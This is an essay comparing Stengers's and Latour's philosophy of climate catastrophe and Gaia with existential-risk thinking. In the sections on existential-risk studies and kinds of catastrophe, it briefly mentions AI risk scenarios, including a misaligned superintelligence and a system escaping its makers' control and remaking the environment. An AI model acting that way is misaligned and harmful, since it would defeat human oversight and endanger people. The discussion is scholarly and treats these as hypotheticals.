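# Planetary catastrophe in Latour, Stengers and the ecomodernists, compared with existential-risk thinking about AI

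## Anthropocene, Gaia and existential risk: the terms and where they came from

Planetary catastrophe became a subject for philosophers and social scientists in the first decades of this century, and two bodies of writing about it developed with little contact between them. In 2009 the Belgian philosopher of science Isabelle Stengers described climate change as the intrusion of Gaia, an Earth that asks nothing of humans and is indifferent to how they respond. She gave no probabilities and asked how people could respond without barbarism to a change already under way. In 2020 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, in which he gave artificial intelligence about a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity's prospects within the next hundred years. Ord needed numbers he could compare to judge which dangers deserve the most effort.

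The French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour took up the idea of Gaia alongside Stengers. The ecomodernists, who hold that technology and intensive development can separate human welfare from environmental damage, opposed them both. Ord belongs to existential-risk studies, a field that took shape in the same years. These arguments take their terms from geology, atmospheric chemistry, economics and environmental law, and some of the terms changed meaning as they were adopted.

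### The Anthropocene

The word Anthropocene came into wide use through a two-page newsletter article. *The Anthropocene* (Crutzen and Stoermer, 2000) proposed it as the name of the current geological epoch, to replace the Holocene, the ten to twelve thousand years since the last ice age. Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist, and Eugene Stoermer, who studied life in lakes, supported the proposal with figures on human impact. Human activity had transformed 30 to 50 per cent of the land surface. It fixed more nitrogen for fertiliser than all land ecosystems fixed naturally, used more than half of the accessible fresh water, and had raised atmospheric carbon dioxide by more than 30 per cent and methane by more than 100 per cent. They dated the start to the late eighteenth century, when ice cores begin to show greenhouse gases rising and James Watt improved the steam engine, but admitted that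 any exact date was somewhat arbitrary.

In their article, Crutzen and Stoermer also wrote that humanity would remain a major geological force for millennia, barring an enormous volcanic eruption, an unexpected epidemic, a large nuclear war, an asteroid impact, a new ice age or continued plundering of the Earth's resources. Most of these disasters would fit in a textbook on existential risk, but Crutzen and Stoermer treated them as events that might cut the Anthropocene short. The term itself refers to a change in the condition of the Earth and implies nothing about how, or whether, humanity ends.

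Geologists then tried to make the epoch official. In 2009 a subcommission of the International Commission on Stratigraphy (ICS), the body that defines units of geological time, set up a working group. *What should the Anthropocene mean?* (Zalasiewicz, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the group moved the starting date to the mid-twentieth century once fuller data showed that the steepest changes came after the Second World War. A formal epoch needs a reference layer in rock or sediment. The group considered twelve candidates and chose mud at the bottom of Crawford Lake in Ontario, where plutonium rises sharply between the summer and autumn layers of 1952, the year of the first hydrogen-bomb test.

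The subcommission rejected the proposal in March 2024 by 12 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions, according to the International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS). The IUGS also set out the main objections. Early farming, the colonisation of the Americas and the industrial revolution had all left marks long before 1950. The proposed unit would so far have lasted less than one human lifetime, while other units span thousands or millions of years. Human effects also began at different times in different places, so no single horizon could mark their onset everywhere. Some critics preferred to call the Anthropocene an "event", which needs no formal boundary, and compared it to the long rise of oxygen in the early atmosphere.

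The losing side disputed the procedure. Martin Head, a vice-chair of the subcommission, told Eos, an earth-science magazine, that the working group had no opportunity to revise its proposal and that breaches of the statutes put the vote in doubt. IUGS dismissed the complaint, and its ruling allows no appeal, as Climate & Capitalism's *Top geology body denies appeal, rejects Anthropocene proposal* (2024) reported with evident displeasure. Two years later, no proposal to reopen the matter had won much support in the commission, according to Mapping Ignorance's *What the Anthropocene rejection reveals about scientific cultures* (2026).

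The word "Anthropocene" survived because the geologists had rejected a rank and a date, and hardly anyone outside geology had been using it for either. "Everything we say about the human impact over the planet is true," the sedimentary geologist Renato de Almeida told Eos; he objected to calling it an epoch. Even IUGS and ICS, in the statement that confirmed the rejection, called the term "an invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system". Earth-system scientists use it when they model how far conditions have departed from those of the Holocene. Historians and philosophers use it to ask how human activity came to rival natural forces, and whose activity it was. In international relations, *How should IR deal with the “end of the world”?* (2023) treats fear of human extinction as one of several anxieties that the Anthropocene has raised, along with doubts about whether humans are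 fit to be stewards of a planet. Zalasiewicz and colleagues would still like everyone to date the Anthropocene from the 1950s, to avoid confusion. That is reasonable, but the arguments of Stengers and Latour do not depend on that date.

### The Gaia hypothesis

The idea of the Anthropocene centres on human beings, whereas the older idea of Gaia began with microbes and gases. The British chemist James Lovelock and the American biologist Lynn Margulis developed it in the early 1970s from a puzzle about the Earth's past. In *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*, Lovelock and Margulis (1974) wrote that the planet has had liquid water and a nearly neutral pH for as long as life has existed, which they took to be 3.2 billion years. Over that time the sun grew at least 30 per cent brighter. The air was a further clue because, unlike the atmospheres of Mars and Venus, it is a chemically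 unstable mixture of gases that something must keep replenishing. They hypothesised that living things together keep the climate and the chemistry of the surface in a state that suits life.

Biologists, including Richard Dawkins, objected that natural selection favours organisms that leave more offspring, and that it was hard to see how it could produce organisms that look after a planet. Lovelock denied that he and Margulis had ever assumed foresight or purpose, and in *Gaia as seen through the atmosphere* he set out a model in which regulation follows automatically from ordinary growth. The model, Daisyworld, is an imaginary planet with dark and pale daisies, which both grow best at a little over 22°C.

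While the sun is faint, dark daisies grow better because they absorb more light and warm the ground around them. As they spread, the planet absorbs more sunlight and warms. When the sun brightens, the dark patches overheat, and pale daisies spread because they reflect light and stay cooler. The planet then reflects more sunlight and warms far less than it otherwise would. Its temperature stays nearly level over a long stretch of solar brightening, though each daisy only grows where it can. Past a certain brightness, even a planet covered in pale daisies is too hot. The daisies die, the planet reflects less sunlight, and the temperature jumps.

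Daisyworld shows that regulation is possible without purpose. It doesn't show that the Earth works that way, and some real feedbacks amplify warming instead of limiting it. For example, warming may thaw frozen ground, which releases methane, which warms the air further. Lovelock (1989) conceded that the early papers had been "sometimes poetic, rather than scientific". He restated Gaia as a theory in which life and its material surroundings evolve as one tightly coupled process, and climate regulation arises from the coupling.

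The most thorough scientific criticism of the Gaia hypothesis was a 2013 book by the Earth-system scientist Toby Tyrrell, who split the hypothesis into claims that evidence could test. He accepted that organisms have greatly altered the Earth's environment, but rejected the claims that the environment is especially well suited to life and that it has stayed stable. He also doubted that feedbacks from living things were the main reason the planet had remained habitable. He thought luck had played a part, which is easy to overlook because observers can only exist on a planet where life has lasted. Tyrrell preferred the view that life and environment have shaped each other with no guarantee of a good result, and he warned against trusting the planet to absorb human damage. The ecologist David Wilkinson agreed with much of this but thought that mutual shaping was itself a version of Gaia rather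 than a rival to it.

The idea that life and its environment shape each other is close to generally accepted, but the stronger claim that life regulates the planet has weak scientific support. Stengers adopted only the first idea. She thought Lovelock had perhaps gone too far in promising stability, and the Gaia of her book is touchy and unpredictable, so Tyrrell's criticism largely does not apply to her.

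### Three fields

Stengers and Latour came to climate change from science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how scientific knowledge and technologies are made and gain authority. STS researchers observe scientists at work. In the 1970s Latour spent nearly two years in a Californian laboratory, studying how biochemists turned instrument traces into statements that nobody disputed any more. He and others later developed actor-network theory, which counts microbes, instruments and other nonhuman things as participants in a controversy because they affect its outcome. The Anthropocene vote lends itself to STS analysis. The working group had recruited lawyers and humanities scholars, but the commission's officers then agreed that only the group's geoscientists could vote on the proposal. Mapping Ignorance asks a typical STS question about the proposal: why geologists anchored the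 Anthropocene in a film of radioactive particles when they could have chosen mines, cities and landfills.

The start of existential-risk studies is easier to date. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace it to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was founded at Cambridge in 2012, and the Oxford institute closed in 2024. Beard and Torres count Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* and the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* among the field's forerunners, so it shares some ancestors with the environmental movement. Scientists had long warned of particular disasters, but Bostrom grouped dangers by their outcome. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or to curtail its potential permanently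 and drastically. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk published in 2024, likewise uses the term for extinction and for any other way humanity could lose its entire potential for good.

Which futures count as existential catastrophes depends on what "potential" means. Bostrom was a transhumanist, who thought that people should use technology to move beyond their biological limits. One of the four classes in his 2002 scheme, the "crunch", covers futures in which human life continues but never develops into something posthuman. Read literally, this means that a world where people live on contentedly as they are counts as an existential catastrophe. Few environmental writers would call that a catastrophe. Later work in the field relied less on transhumanism. Beard and Torres trace a second wave, after 2009, to longtermism, an ethical view that gives great weight to the value of the far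 future, and a third to researchers who study how failures spread through global systems.

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. It overlaps with existential-risk studies, but many people who work on AI safety have no view about extinction. Its best-known problem is alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals people actually want it to pursue. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes a failure of this kind, in which a superintelligent machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculator. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, lists three routes from AI to global catastrophe: people might use it to fight more destructive wars, it might advance dangerous sciences faster than anyone can govern them, or its makers might lose control of a system more capable than they are.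 The last route is the most directly linked to extinction, and researchers disagree sharply about how likely it is. In 2023 many prominent technologists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority but did not mention climate change.

### Risk, uncertainty and precaution

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, the possible outcomes have known probabilities, as with dice or a large pool of insured houses. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown because the case is too new or too unusual for past records to supply them. Asteroids come close to risk in Knight's sense. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95 per cent of those more than a kilometre wide, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for an impact in the coming century. Engineered pathogens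 are closer to uncertainty, because there is no series of past cases that could settle how dangerous they are. One pair of researchers ÓhÉigeartaigh cites called the chance of extinction "extremely low", while Ord put the danger at 1 in 30 for the century.

Many philosophers and statisticians reply that a probability can also express a degree of belief, and that anyone who has to choose between dangers uses such probabilities, even if they never write them down. Ord's one in ten for AI is a degree of belief. Others in his field distrust the practice. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation roughly even odds of surviving this century, and Beard and Torres judge that number to be of little scientific value, though they grant that it drew attention to the subject. The term "existential risk" therefore does not imply that the probability is known, and usually it is not.

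The precautionary principle in environmental law holds that a serious or irreversible harm may justify measures before the risk is scientifically proven. Governments adopted a weak version at the Rio Earth summit of 1992, where they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against such harm. Stronger versions require whoever introduces a technology to show that it is safe. Critics answer that a ban can also cause harm, because people may go without a medicine or a source of energy. They add that a strong version, applied consistently, would forbid both the technology and the ban. The principle permits early action but does not specify how much to do or which of several unproven harms to address first.

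### Four things called catastrophe

Extinction means that no human beings are left, which is a hard condition to meet. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

Collapse of civilisation means that the institutions and supply systems that large populations depend on break down, but some people survive. One estimate in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review is that more than five billion people would die after a nuclear war between Russia and the United States, mainly from famine, though other modellers expect less soot and milder effects. Even so, ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Collapse can also affect only part of humanity, as when epidemics that arrived with European colonists killed about 90 per cent of the indigenous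 population of the Americas.

Loss of habitable conditions begins with a physical change in the Earth, when heat, water, soil or sea level passes the limits of what people in a place can live with. It happens gradually and region by region, and it can cause the other three. Zalasiewicz and colleagues think the word Anthropocene spread so far beyond geology because of concern about habitability. Climate change is the usual example of such a loss, though AI could in principle cause one too. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a loss-of-control scenario in which a machine indifferent to human survival remakes the environment for its own ends.

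A brutal social order can arise among survivors however many people die. Governments and markets may keep working for some people, while those with the means defend their own territory and abandon everyone else. Stengers calls this barbarism, and she pictured it as New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but on a planetary scale.

Existential risk, as Bostrom and Ord define it, cuts across all four because it requires permanent loss. Extinction always qualifies. Collapse qualifies only if humanity never recovers, and a brutal order only if it never ends. A century of famine behind guarded borders, followed by recovery, would not be an existential catastrophe, although it could easily exceed the ten million deaths that Bostrom and a co-editor once proposed as the threshold for a global one. Barbarism in Stengers's sense need not be permanent, so that century would count as barbarism from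 its first year.

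## Stengers on the intrusion of Gaia

Stengers (2015) traces the argument of *In Catastrophic Times* to a debate on Belgian television, where she said that people were "exceptionally ill-equipped" to deal with global warming. Some listeners later told her that the remark had stayed with them. She wanted to understand why people who know what is happening to the climate respond so badly, and what they would need to respond without barbarism. The book came out in French in 2009, and she added a preface to the English edition about what had since gone worse than she expected.

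### Two histories and a cold panic

Stengers thinks that people in rich countries live in two histories at once. In the familiar history of economic growth and competition, people know what they are expected to do (work harder, accept cuts, keep up with rivals), but nobody can explain how more growth would repair the damage that growth has done. The other is the history of a changing climate. Scientists can describe what is happening, but nobody knows what people need to do about it.

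Governments still act within the history of growth. Stengers calls politicians, officials and the experts who side with them "guardians", the translator's word for *nos responsables* (those responsible for us). In her account, they have handed the future to the market and kept only the task of managing how the public behaves. They tell people to keep consuming and also to think about their carbon footprints. She takes the general acceptance of such contradictory messages as a sign of "cold panic", which the guardians share. They hope that a new technology will save everyone or that an enormous disaster will convert the public, and meanwhile they try to keep people calm. Her example is the French officials who maintained that the radioactive dust from Chernobyl had stopped at the border.

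Beuret (2017), in *Isabelle Stengers, ‘In Catastrophic Times’*, doubts that whole societies are in this state, since many people believe in climate change without thinking it very serious. Figures in Stengers's own preface support this doubt. She reports that the share of Americans who took climate change seriously fell from 71 to 44 per cent between 2007 and 2011, which looks more like indifference than panic. Beuret adds that fear does not always paralyse, and that fear of migrants has energised political movements. These objections weaken her account of how barbarism arrives, but they hardly make barbarism less likely, because frightened people who organise to keep others out are part of what she means by the word.

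Capitalism, unlike the guardians, does not panic in her account, because it cannot hesitate. She takes from Marx the idea of capitalism as a machine, so she does not blame the greed of business people. A chief executive may see that a product is dangerous, but the system sooner or later punishes anyone who holds back from an opportunity. Climate change then becomes a source of new business, such as trade in carbon quotas. Her account is more convincing as a claim that companies will not stop themselves. It is too strong if it means that nobody can stop them, because European governments did stop some in her own main example.

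### A name chosen for its effects

Stengers had used the name Gaia since at least December 1999, when she gave the lecture published as *Faire avec Gaïa* (2006). Latour also took up the name. He had admitted in an earlier book, quoted in *Cosmopolitics. In Conversation with Isabelle Stengers* (2024), that he had "shamelessly looted" her work. In the 2009 book, Stengers explains that naming something gives it the power to make people think and feel in a certain way, and does not state a truth about it. If people call climate change a problem, they expect a solution, after which everyone can go back to what they were doing. Stengers instead describes Gaia as an intruder, which comes uninvited and takes no notice of the damage it does. She insists that this intruder will not leave, and that there will be no "afterwards" in which people can again ignore how the Earth reacts to them.

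Stengers's use of the name Gaia depends on scientific facts. She accepts what climate scientists have found about rising greenhouse gases and the reactions they set off, and she keeps Lovelock and Margulis's idea of the Earth as a coupled system. She adds a view of how people should take those findings, which she develops largely by saying what Gaia is not.

Gaia is not threatened, because the microbes that did most to make the planet habitable will carry on whatever happens to humans. People therefore cannot cast themselves as her protectors. Gaia is not vengeful either. The poorest regions will suffer first, along with animals that did nothing to cause the problem, and no one seeking justice would choose those victims. Stengers therefore objects to Lovelock's talk of Gaia's revenge. She objects far more strongly to his suggestion that humanity should shrink to about 500 million people to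 live in harmony with the planet, since Gaia demands nothing. Fighting Gaia also makes no sense. People can fight what provoked her, above all capitalism, but they must learn to "compose" with Gaia herself, that is, to live with something they cannot command or placate.

Stengers also meant this to unsettle her allies on the left. She feared that anticapitalists would call global warming one more crime of capitalism and carry on as before, putting off everything else until capitalism was defeated.

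If the name Gaia is a tool, people should judge it by its effects, including the bad ones. Nocek (2018), in *On the Risk of Gaia for an Ecology of Practices*, compares it to what the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called a proposition, a "lure for feeling" a world that might exist, which people evaluate by its effects. The media theorist McKenzie Wark, reviewing the book in Public Seminar (2015), thought the name a rhetorical risk, above all in the United States, where it suggests hippie mysticism and where climate scientists were facing a political witch hunt. Wark felt more obliged to defend respect for science. Stengers knew that people might misunderstand her, and kept the name partly because it first came from scientists. Her reviewers rely mostly on their own reactions to judge whether the name has made people think, which is an empirical question.

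### Barbarism and the end of the world

Stengers mentions human extinction only briefly. In the 2015 preface she writes that fracking and deep-water drilling have made enough oil and gas available to disrupt the climate beyond control, and that the Earth may then become uninhabitable for species like ours. It might even become a dead planet like Venus, though nobody would be left to find out. She gives this two sentences and bases no argument on it. Her concern, which she reaches a few pages later, is how a civilisation dies. Even if one is dying, she writes, "there are many manners of dying, some being more ugly than others."

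Stengers takes the word "barbarism" from Rosa Luxemburg, the Marxist who wrote from prison in 1915 that the future held either socialism or barbarism. Stengers sees barbarism in the response to Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans, where the rich found shelter and the authorities abandoned the poor. On a planetary scale, she expects the rich to have wind power, solar panels and perhaps biofuel for their cars, and everyone else to have nothing comparable.

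People can also recognise barbarism early by its refrain, "we have to, we have no choice." Stengers had already heard it used about undocumented migrants in Europe. Each time people accept it, something they had thought intolerable becomes a habit. She can therefore identify catastrophe from how governments treat people now, without a forecast or a death count, but she cannot tell from this how much worse things will get.

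Awkwardly, Stengers uses nearly the same phrase herself when she writes that to name Gaia is to accept that "there is no choice". She means that people cannot choose whether to face the Earth's reaction, whereas the refrain means that they cannot choose what to do. The distinction is valid, but it is too subtle to convey easily in a political slogan.

### The refusal of genetically modified crops

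Stengers's evidence that people can do better is the European resistance to genetically modified (GM) crops. By her account, the French prime minister Alain Juppé refused in February 1997 to authorise three varieties of GM maize, against the advice of the state's own expert commission. The commission had seen a risk that genes for weedkiller resistance could spread from GM rapeseed to other plants, and had considered monitoring the crop once it was on sale, which Stengers remarks would have made commercial use part of the experiment. The commission saw no such problem with maize, which has no related plants in Europe. But scientists were openly divided, activists had begun to act, and mad cow disease had ruined trust in experts. More than ten years later, European governments still had not managed to settle the matter, despite pressure from the United States, the World Trade Organization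 and industry.

The refusal mattered less to her than what people learned on the way. She began by objecting to the arrogance of scientists who promised to end world hunger. She then discovered that the experts relied on thin reports written by the companies, and that trade secrecy blocked most requests for more information. Most of the trial fields that activists destroyed, she says, were used to test seeds for approval, not to study their effects on the surroundings. Groups that had never worked together began to compare what they knew, first about the plants and then about patents, the power of seed companies and who pays for research.

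Panels of ordinary citizens also asked the experts how many researchers would monitor the crops, for how long and at whose expense, and what would happen if things went wrong. Stengers draws from their questions a different way to introduce a technology: starting small, going slowly enough to turn back, and having the company pay for the monitoring without running it. Members chosen by lot have no expert reputation to defend, and she thinks the panels worked because nobody first put them through a genetics course that presented the crops as simply the next step in science, not because the citizens were unusually wise.

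Nocek points out that such learning can have harsh consequences for those involved. The Catholic University of Leuven dismissed the researcher Barbara Van Dyck after she publicly endorsed an action against GM potatoes in Belgium. Stengers herself names other limits. GM crops spread across the Americas and Asia anyway, and officials have since turned many citizen panels into a way to label innovations acceptable. People also cannot refuse a warmer climate as they could a crop. A public might learn a great deal and ask good questions, yet still refuse something useful, and Stengers does not try to work out whether Europe gained or lost by its refusal.

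### Paying attention and the precautionary principle

In Stengers's terms, the GM dispute revived the art of paying attention. This art involves looking beyond what is already marked as important and finding consequences that connect matters usually kept apart, such as a gene for insect resistance and a small farmer's debts. She thinks economic development has depended on a right not to pay attention, which companies claim and states protect.

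The precautionary principle permits action before proof, but it does not fully restore the art of paying attention. Stengers calls it perfectly reasonable but timid, for two reasons. It covers only risks to health and the environment, so it ignores the harm when a product ruins small farmers in India. Any measure must also be "proportionate". According to Stengers, this means that officials weigh the risk against the losses the measure would cause to whoever wants to sell the product, rather than against the product's benefit to everyone, and leave the market to decide what the product is worth.

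Her example is a GM crop that produces its own insecticide. Biologists expected insects to become resistant to it. A ban would have been disproportionate, so the authorities made rules to slow the resistance and hoped farmers would follow them. The farmers bore the trouble and expense, and the company kept its product on the market.

This is Stengers's reading of how officials apply the principle, and the word "proportionate" doesn't require them to apply it that way. They could also weigh social harm and public benefit. But that would be a large change, because they would have to ask whether anyone needs the product, a question she says they now leave to buyers.

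### Infernal alternatives

Stengers and Philippe Pignarre coined the term "infernal alternative" in an earlier book, *Capitalist Sorcery*. For example, workers who ask for a raise are told that the firm will move abroad, and campaigners against the price of patented medicines are told that cheaper drugs would end research. Such threats may be real, but Stengers and Pignarre argue that people created the situation through many small reorganisations that left workers or patients with fewer ways to resist, and that it then looks like a law of economics. The promoters of GM crops tried the same tactic, warning of a brain drain and of better crops that Europe would never get, but they had improvised the threats too late and convinced few people.

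In the 2015 preface she foresees an infernal alternative for the whole planet, which Wark sums up as barbarism or barbarism. First, companies and their allies deny global warming, and emissions rise. Then new voices say it is too late to cut emissions and that only geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, can keep temperatures down. Private firms profit at public expense while oil and gas extraction continues. If the technique works, it can never stop. A scheme to reflect sunlight, for instance, would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so the suppressed warming would return once the scheme ended. Humanity would depend permanently on whoever ran it, and they would tell people that "either it's us, your saviors, or it's the end of the world."

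The example gives Stengers a reason not to argue from extinction, because the worse the threatened end, the more a self-appointed saviour can demand. But true warnings have the same form as manufactured ones. After decades of high emissions, reflecting sunlight might really be the lesser harm for people in the hottest countries, regardless of who caused the delay or profited from it. Knowing who set up the choice helps in deciding whom to trust and who should pay, but it doesn't settle which option is less bad. The same is true when governments say they must race to build advanced AI because a rival will otherwise build it first.

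### Remedy or poison

When a guardian objects that a proposal "could be dangerous", Stengers replies that everything effective is dangerous. She borrows the Greek word *pharmakon*, a drug that heals or poisons depending on the dose and the use. A pharmakon has no fixed nature, so nobody can certify it as permanently safe, and people have to learn how to handle it. A guarantee can even do harm, because people stop being careful with something they have been told is safe. She wants people who see a danger to ask how they can help avoid it, rather than use it as a reason to end the discussion.

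She applies this to political methods as well as technologies. American activists who practise nonviolent direct action assume that the police and the courts will try to turn them against one another. Before an action, they discuss what each person can bear, including prison and heavy fines, so that nobody who drops out is seen as a traitor. In this way they build trust, which could poison the group if they simply took it for granted.

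Her most surprising example is computer programmers. When companies began to patent algorithms, some programmers created the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use and change a program but prevents anyone from taking exclusive possession of the result. Scientists faced a similar loss of control over their work and mostly complained. Stengers attributes the difference to how each group saw itself. Scientists liked to say that the inventor of the axe is not to blame for murders. She writes that programmers never thought their technique was innocent, because they were aware of the possibility of Big Brother from the start.

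That is a lot to conclude from the free software movement. Stengers grants that computing began in military work and still serves control and repression, and she does not think programmers are better people than scientists. Wark, who also admires free software, answered in 2015 that programming was by then at least as closely tied to the state and business as science was. People evidently still sell a technique when they know it may be a poison.

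### Choosing between policies

The book offers little direct help with policy decisions such as whether to fund geoengineering research. Stengers warns readers at the start not to expect an answer to "What is to be done?", because she thinks a ready-made answer would once more give the first and last word to the people who provoked Gaia's intrusion and who now study it with data and models. In *Relearning The Art of Paying Attention* (Savransky and Stengers), the sociologist Martin Savransky observes that she always resists using her concepts to tell others what to do, and quotes her stated aim "to provoke thought".

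The reply is good on who should decide but weaker on how, and Stengers is less neutral than it suggests. She rejects carbon markets, GM crops and geoengineering, distrusts the word degrowth for its "threatening arithmetic rationality", and praises slow food and the exchange of traditional seeds. Judging by the book, her standards include whether the people affected can shape the question, whether they can turn back, and whether the plan requires them to abandon someone. Those standards could rule out some policies, but she does not say how to rank the ones that remain.

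Nocek, a sympathetic reader, thinks Stengers's view of Gaia implies that there is no solution to find. Each response changes the conditions for the next, so people have to learn from the problem and cannot solve it. But he also notes that Stengers calls present responses barbaric without saying what a non-barbaric response would be. He suggests looking for one in Whitehead's idea of civilised learning, and leaves that task to others.

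The gap matters most for decisions that nobody can make locally. Stengers expects responses to come region by region, from people who know their own situation, which is plausible for seeds or farming methods. But carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so somebody has to decide how much everyone may emit. Stengers accepts that people must fight openly over such limits, and she expects the limits to fall hardest on the poor in a world this unequal, but she does not say how anyone should set them.

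## Latour on Gaia, the end of time and politics

Bruno Latour, who credited Stengers with first interesting him in the intrusion of Gaia, spent much of his last decade asking who should have a seat when people negotiate a limit that has to hold for the whole atmosphere. That question comes before the one Stengers did not answer, which is who should set the limit. Latour tried out his answer in a London lecture in 2011 and in the Gifford Lectures on "natural religion" at Edinburgh in 2013. He then rewrote the Edinburgh talks so heavily for a book (French 2015, English 2017) that he called it an entirely different text. Before his death in 2022, he developed the argument further in *Down to Earth* (2018), on politics in the time of Brexit and Donald Trump, and *After Lockdown* (2021), on the pandemic.

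In his London lecture *Waiting for Gaia*, Latour (2011) said that people used to enjoy feeling small beside Niagara Falls or an Arctic glacier because nature was overwhelming and they bore no blame for it. He used figures from the science writer Oliver Morton to show how the proportions had changed. Human civilisation ran on about 13 terawatts, while about 40 flowed out of the Earth's interior, and if everyone lived like North Americans the human figure would reach 100. Latour concluded that humans now measured up to plate tectonics, but this was premature, since they used only about a third as much power. His visitor to the glacier now suspects that people are melting it but cannot identify who is responsible. No individual is, and neither is humanity as a whole, because the rich did most of it, and they have no common institution that could answer for them.

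In *Facing Gaia*, Latour (2017) calls this situation the new climatic regime. Modern people had treated the physical world as the background to their history, but now it takes an active part in that history. He adapted the name from Stefan Aykut and Amy Dahan, who had criticised the United Nations for trying to govern carbon dioxide like any other pollutant.

### Gaia without a whole

Latour uses "Nature", with a capital letter, for the idea, which he dates from Galileo, that everything outside human society is made of the same stuff, obeys the same laws and takes no notice of what people do. Scientists describe Nature as if they stood nowhere in particular. When Galileo pointed his telescope at the Moon, he made the Earth one planet among others. Lovelock reversed this in the 1960s by reasoning that an unstable atmosphere sets the Earth apart from dead planets like Mars. Gaia is therefore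 local, a thin film around one planet, and its history could have gone differently. It also reacts to what people do, though not for their sake.

Latour's Gaia is not an organism either. In the London lecture he denied that it had "any sort of unified agency". Each living thing changes its surroundings to suit itself, and in doing so changes the surroundings of everything else. Over time the resulting loops happened to create conditions for more loops. He thought Tyrrell, the most thorough critic of the Gaia hypothesis, had attacked a more unified Gaia than Lovelock's theory needs. This matters to him politically because a single being that kept the planet healthy could give orders, and people would soon claim to speak for it. He warns at the end of the book that a government in Gaia's name "would be an absolute horror".

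In 2011 Latour called Gaia a set of "cybernetic loops", but by the time of the book he had become wary of comparing it to a control system. The word cybernetics comes from the Greek for a steersman, and the Earth has no steering mechanism, nor did anyone choose its temperature as a designer chooses a thermostat's. When climate scientists say that ice sheets "respond" to warmer water, an engineer may take this as the output of a machine that people could learn to run, which makes geoengineering look like the next step. Latour would rather take it as a protest from something the planners had left out. He and the Earth-system scientist Timothy Lenton returned to the question of deliberate self-regulation in a 2018 paper, *Gaia 2.0*.

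If the Earth reacts to what people do, it becomes a third party to their political quarrels, and they can no longer treat it as a backdrop or appeal to it as a neutral judge. An ice sheet has no interests in the ordinary sense, but Latour applies actor-network theory to it, as he once did to microbes. Somebody then has to speak for the ice, and people can dispute whether they do it well.

Latour is more suspicious of wholes than he needs to be. McKenzie Wark objects in *Bruno Latour* (2017) that Earth scientists do model the planet as a whole, and that we know it has limits through their simulations. Latour had already answered this in 2011, arguing that nobody sees the globe, and that scientists who seem to are looking at a model in a particular laboratory, which draws on measurements from thousands of other places. He is right about how the knowledge is made, but it can still be knowledge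 about the whole planet. The average temperature of the Earth's surface, for example, is a property of the whole planet, even though every thermometer is in a particular place. His suspicion is better directed at people who claim to speak for the whole planet.

### Trust in climate science

Latour made his name by showing how laboratories and institutions produce facts, and critics have asked whether this helped the people who deny climate change. Wark thinks the deniers abuse the language of science studies when they call science just another institution. Latour himself had worried about this in a 2004 essay, *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* He described reading that a Republican strategist wanted politicians to stress the lack of scientific certainty about warming, and recalled that he too had spent years pointing out scientific uncertainty.

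Latour replies that people misunderstood him if they thought a constructed fact was a weak one. He relies on Paul Edwards's history of climate science, *A Vast Machine*. Climatologists combine satellite readings with tree rings, ice cores and old ships' logbooks. A single reading means little until they have used a model to make it comparable with the others, and they use the readings in turn to correct the models. Deniers object that such knowledge is too indirect. Latour compares it to a tapestry, which is full of holes but strong because its threads cross. He adds in his own book that Charles Keeling, who measured carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian volcano for forty years, had to fight funding agencies as well as oil lobbyists to keep his instruments running. Latour hopes that scientists will be more credible if they show the public how all this work is done.

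The charge that science studies caused climate denial is weak. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the American campaign of denial to methods, and in some cases people, from the tobacco industry's defence of smoking. Those people did not need French sociology to cast doubt on science. Latour's hope that showing how science is done would build trust in it has less support. In 2009 hackers published emails in which British climate scientists discussed how to handle their data. The emails gave the public a rare view of how the scientists worked, and opponents presented them as proof of fraud, although several inquiries found none. Seeing how the work is done probably reassures people who already have some reason to trust those doing it.

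Latour also makes the defence harder when he says that scientists should give up the role of referee and accept being "just one party" to the conflict. An oil company is a party too, but it has no network of measurements like the scientists' to support its denials. Latour can give this answer from his own account, though it means that scientists have something other parties lack.

### Living after the apocalypse

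In his sixth lecture, on the end of time, Latour tries to explain why people respond so calmly to strong scientific evidence of planetary catastrophe. When someone shouts that the house is on fire, he says, nobody stops on the stairs to ask whether the firefighters are 90 or 95 per cent likely to get them out. He grants that habit, consumerism, capitalism and paid disinformation may play a part. But people react at once to a terrorist attack and show little concern about the sixth mass extinction, so he thinks they have somehow decided that nothing serious can come from the material world.

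He looks for the origin of this security in religion, drawing on *The New Science of Politics*, a 1952 book by the German-born political philosopher Eric Voegelin. As Latour retells it, early Christians believed that the purpose of history had already been revealed, yet ordinary time went on, and nobody could be sure of their own standing with God. Faith meant bearing that uncertainty, and Augustine kept it bearable by expecting everything from the heavenly city and nothing from the earthly one.

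In the twelfth century the monk Joachim of Fiore added a new age to the scheme. An age of the Spirit, here on Earth, would follow the ages of the Father and the Son, and Joachim used numerology to forecast it. His followers concluded that if heaven was due within history, people could bring it about. Voegelin called this "immanentization", the attempt to pull what lies beyond the world into the world. He saw it as a return of Gnosticism, an ancient religious current that promised certain knowledge in place of faith.

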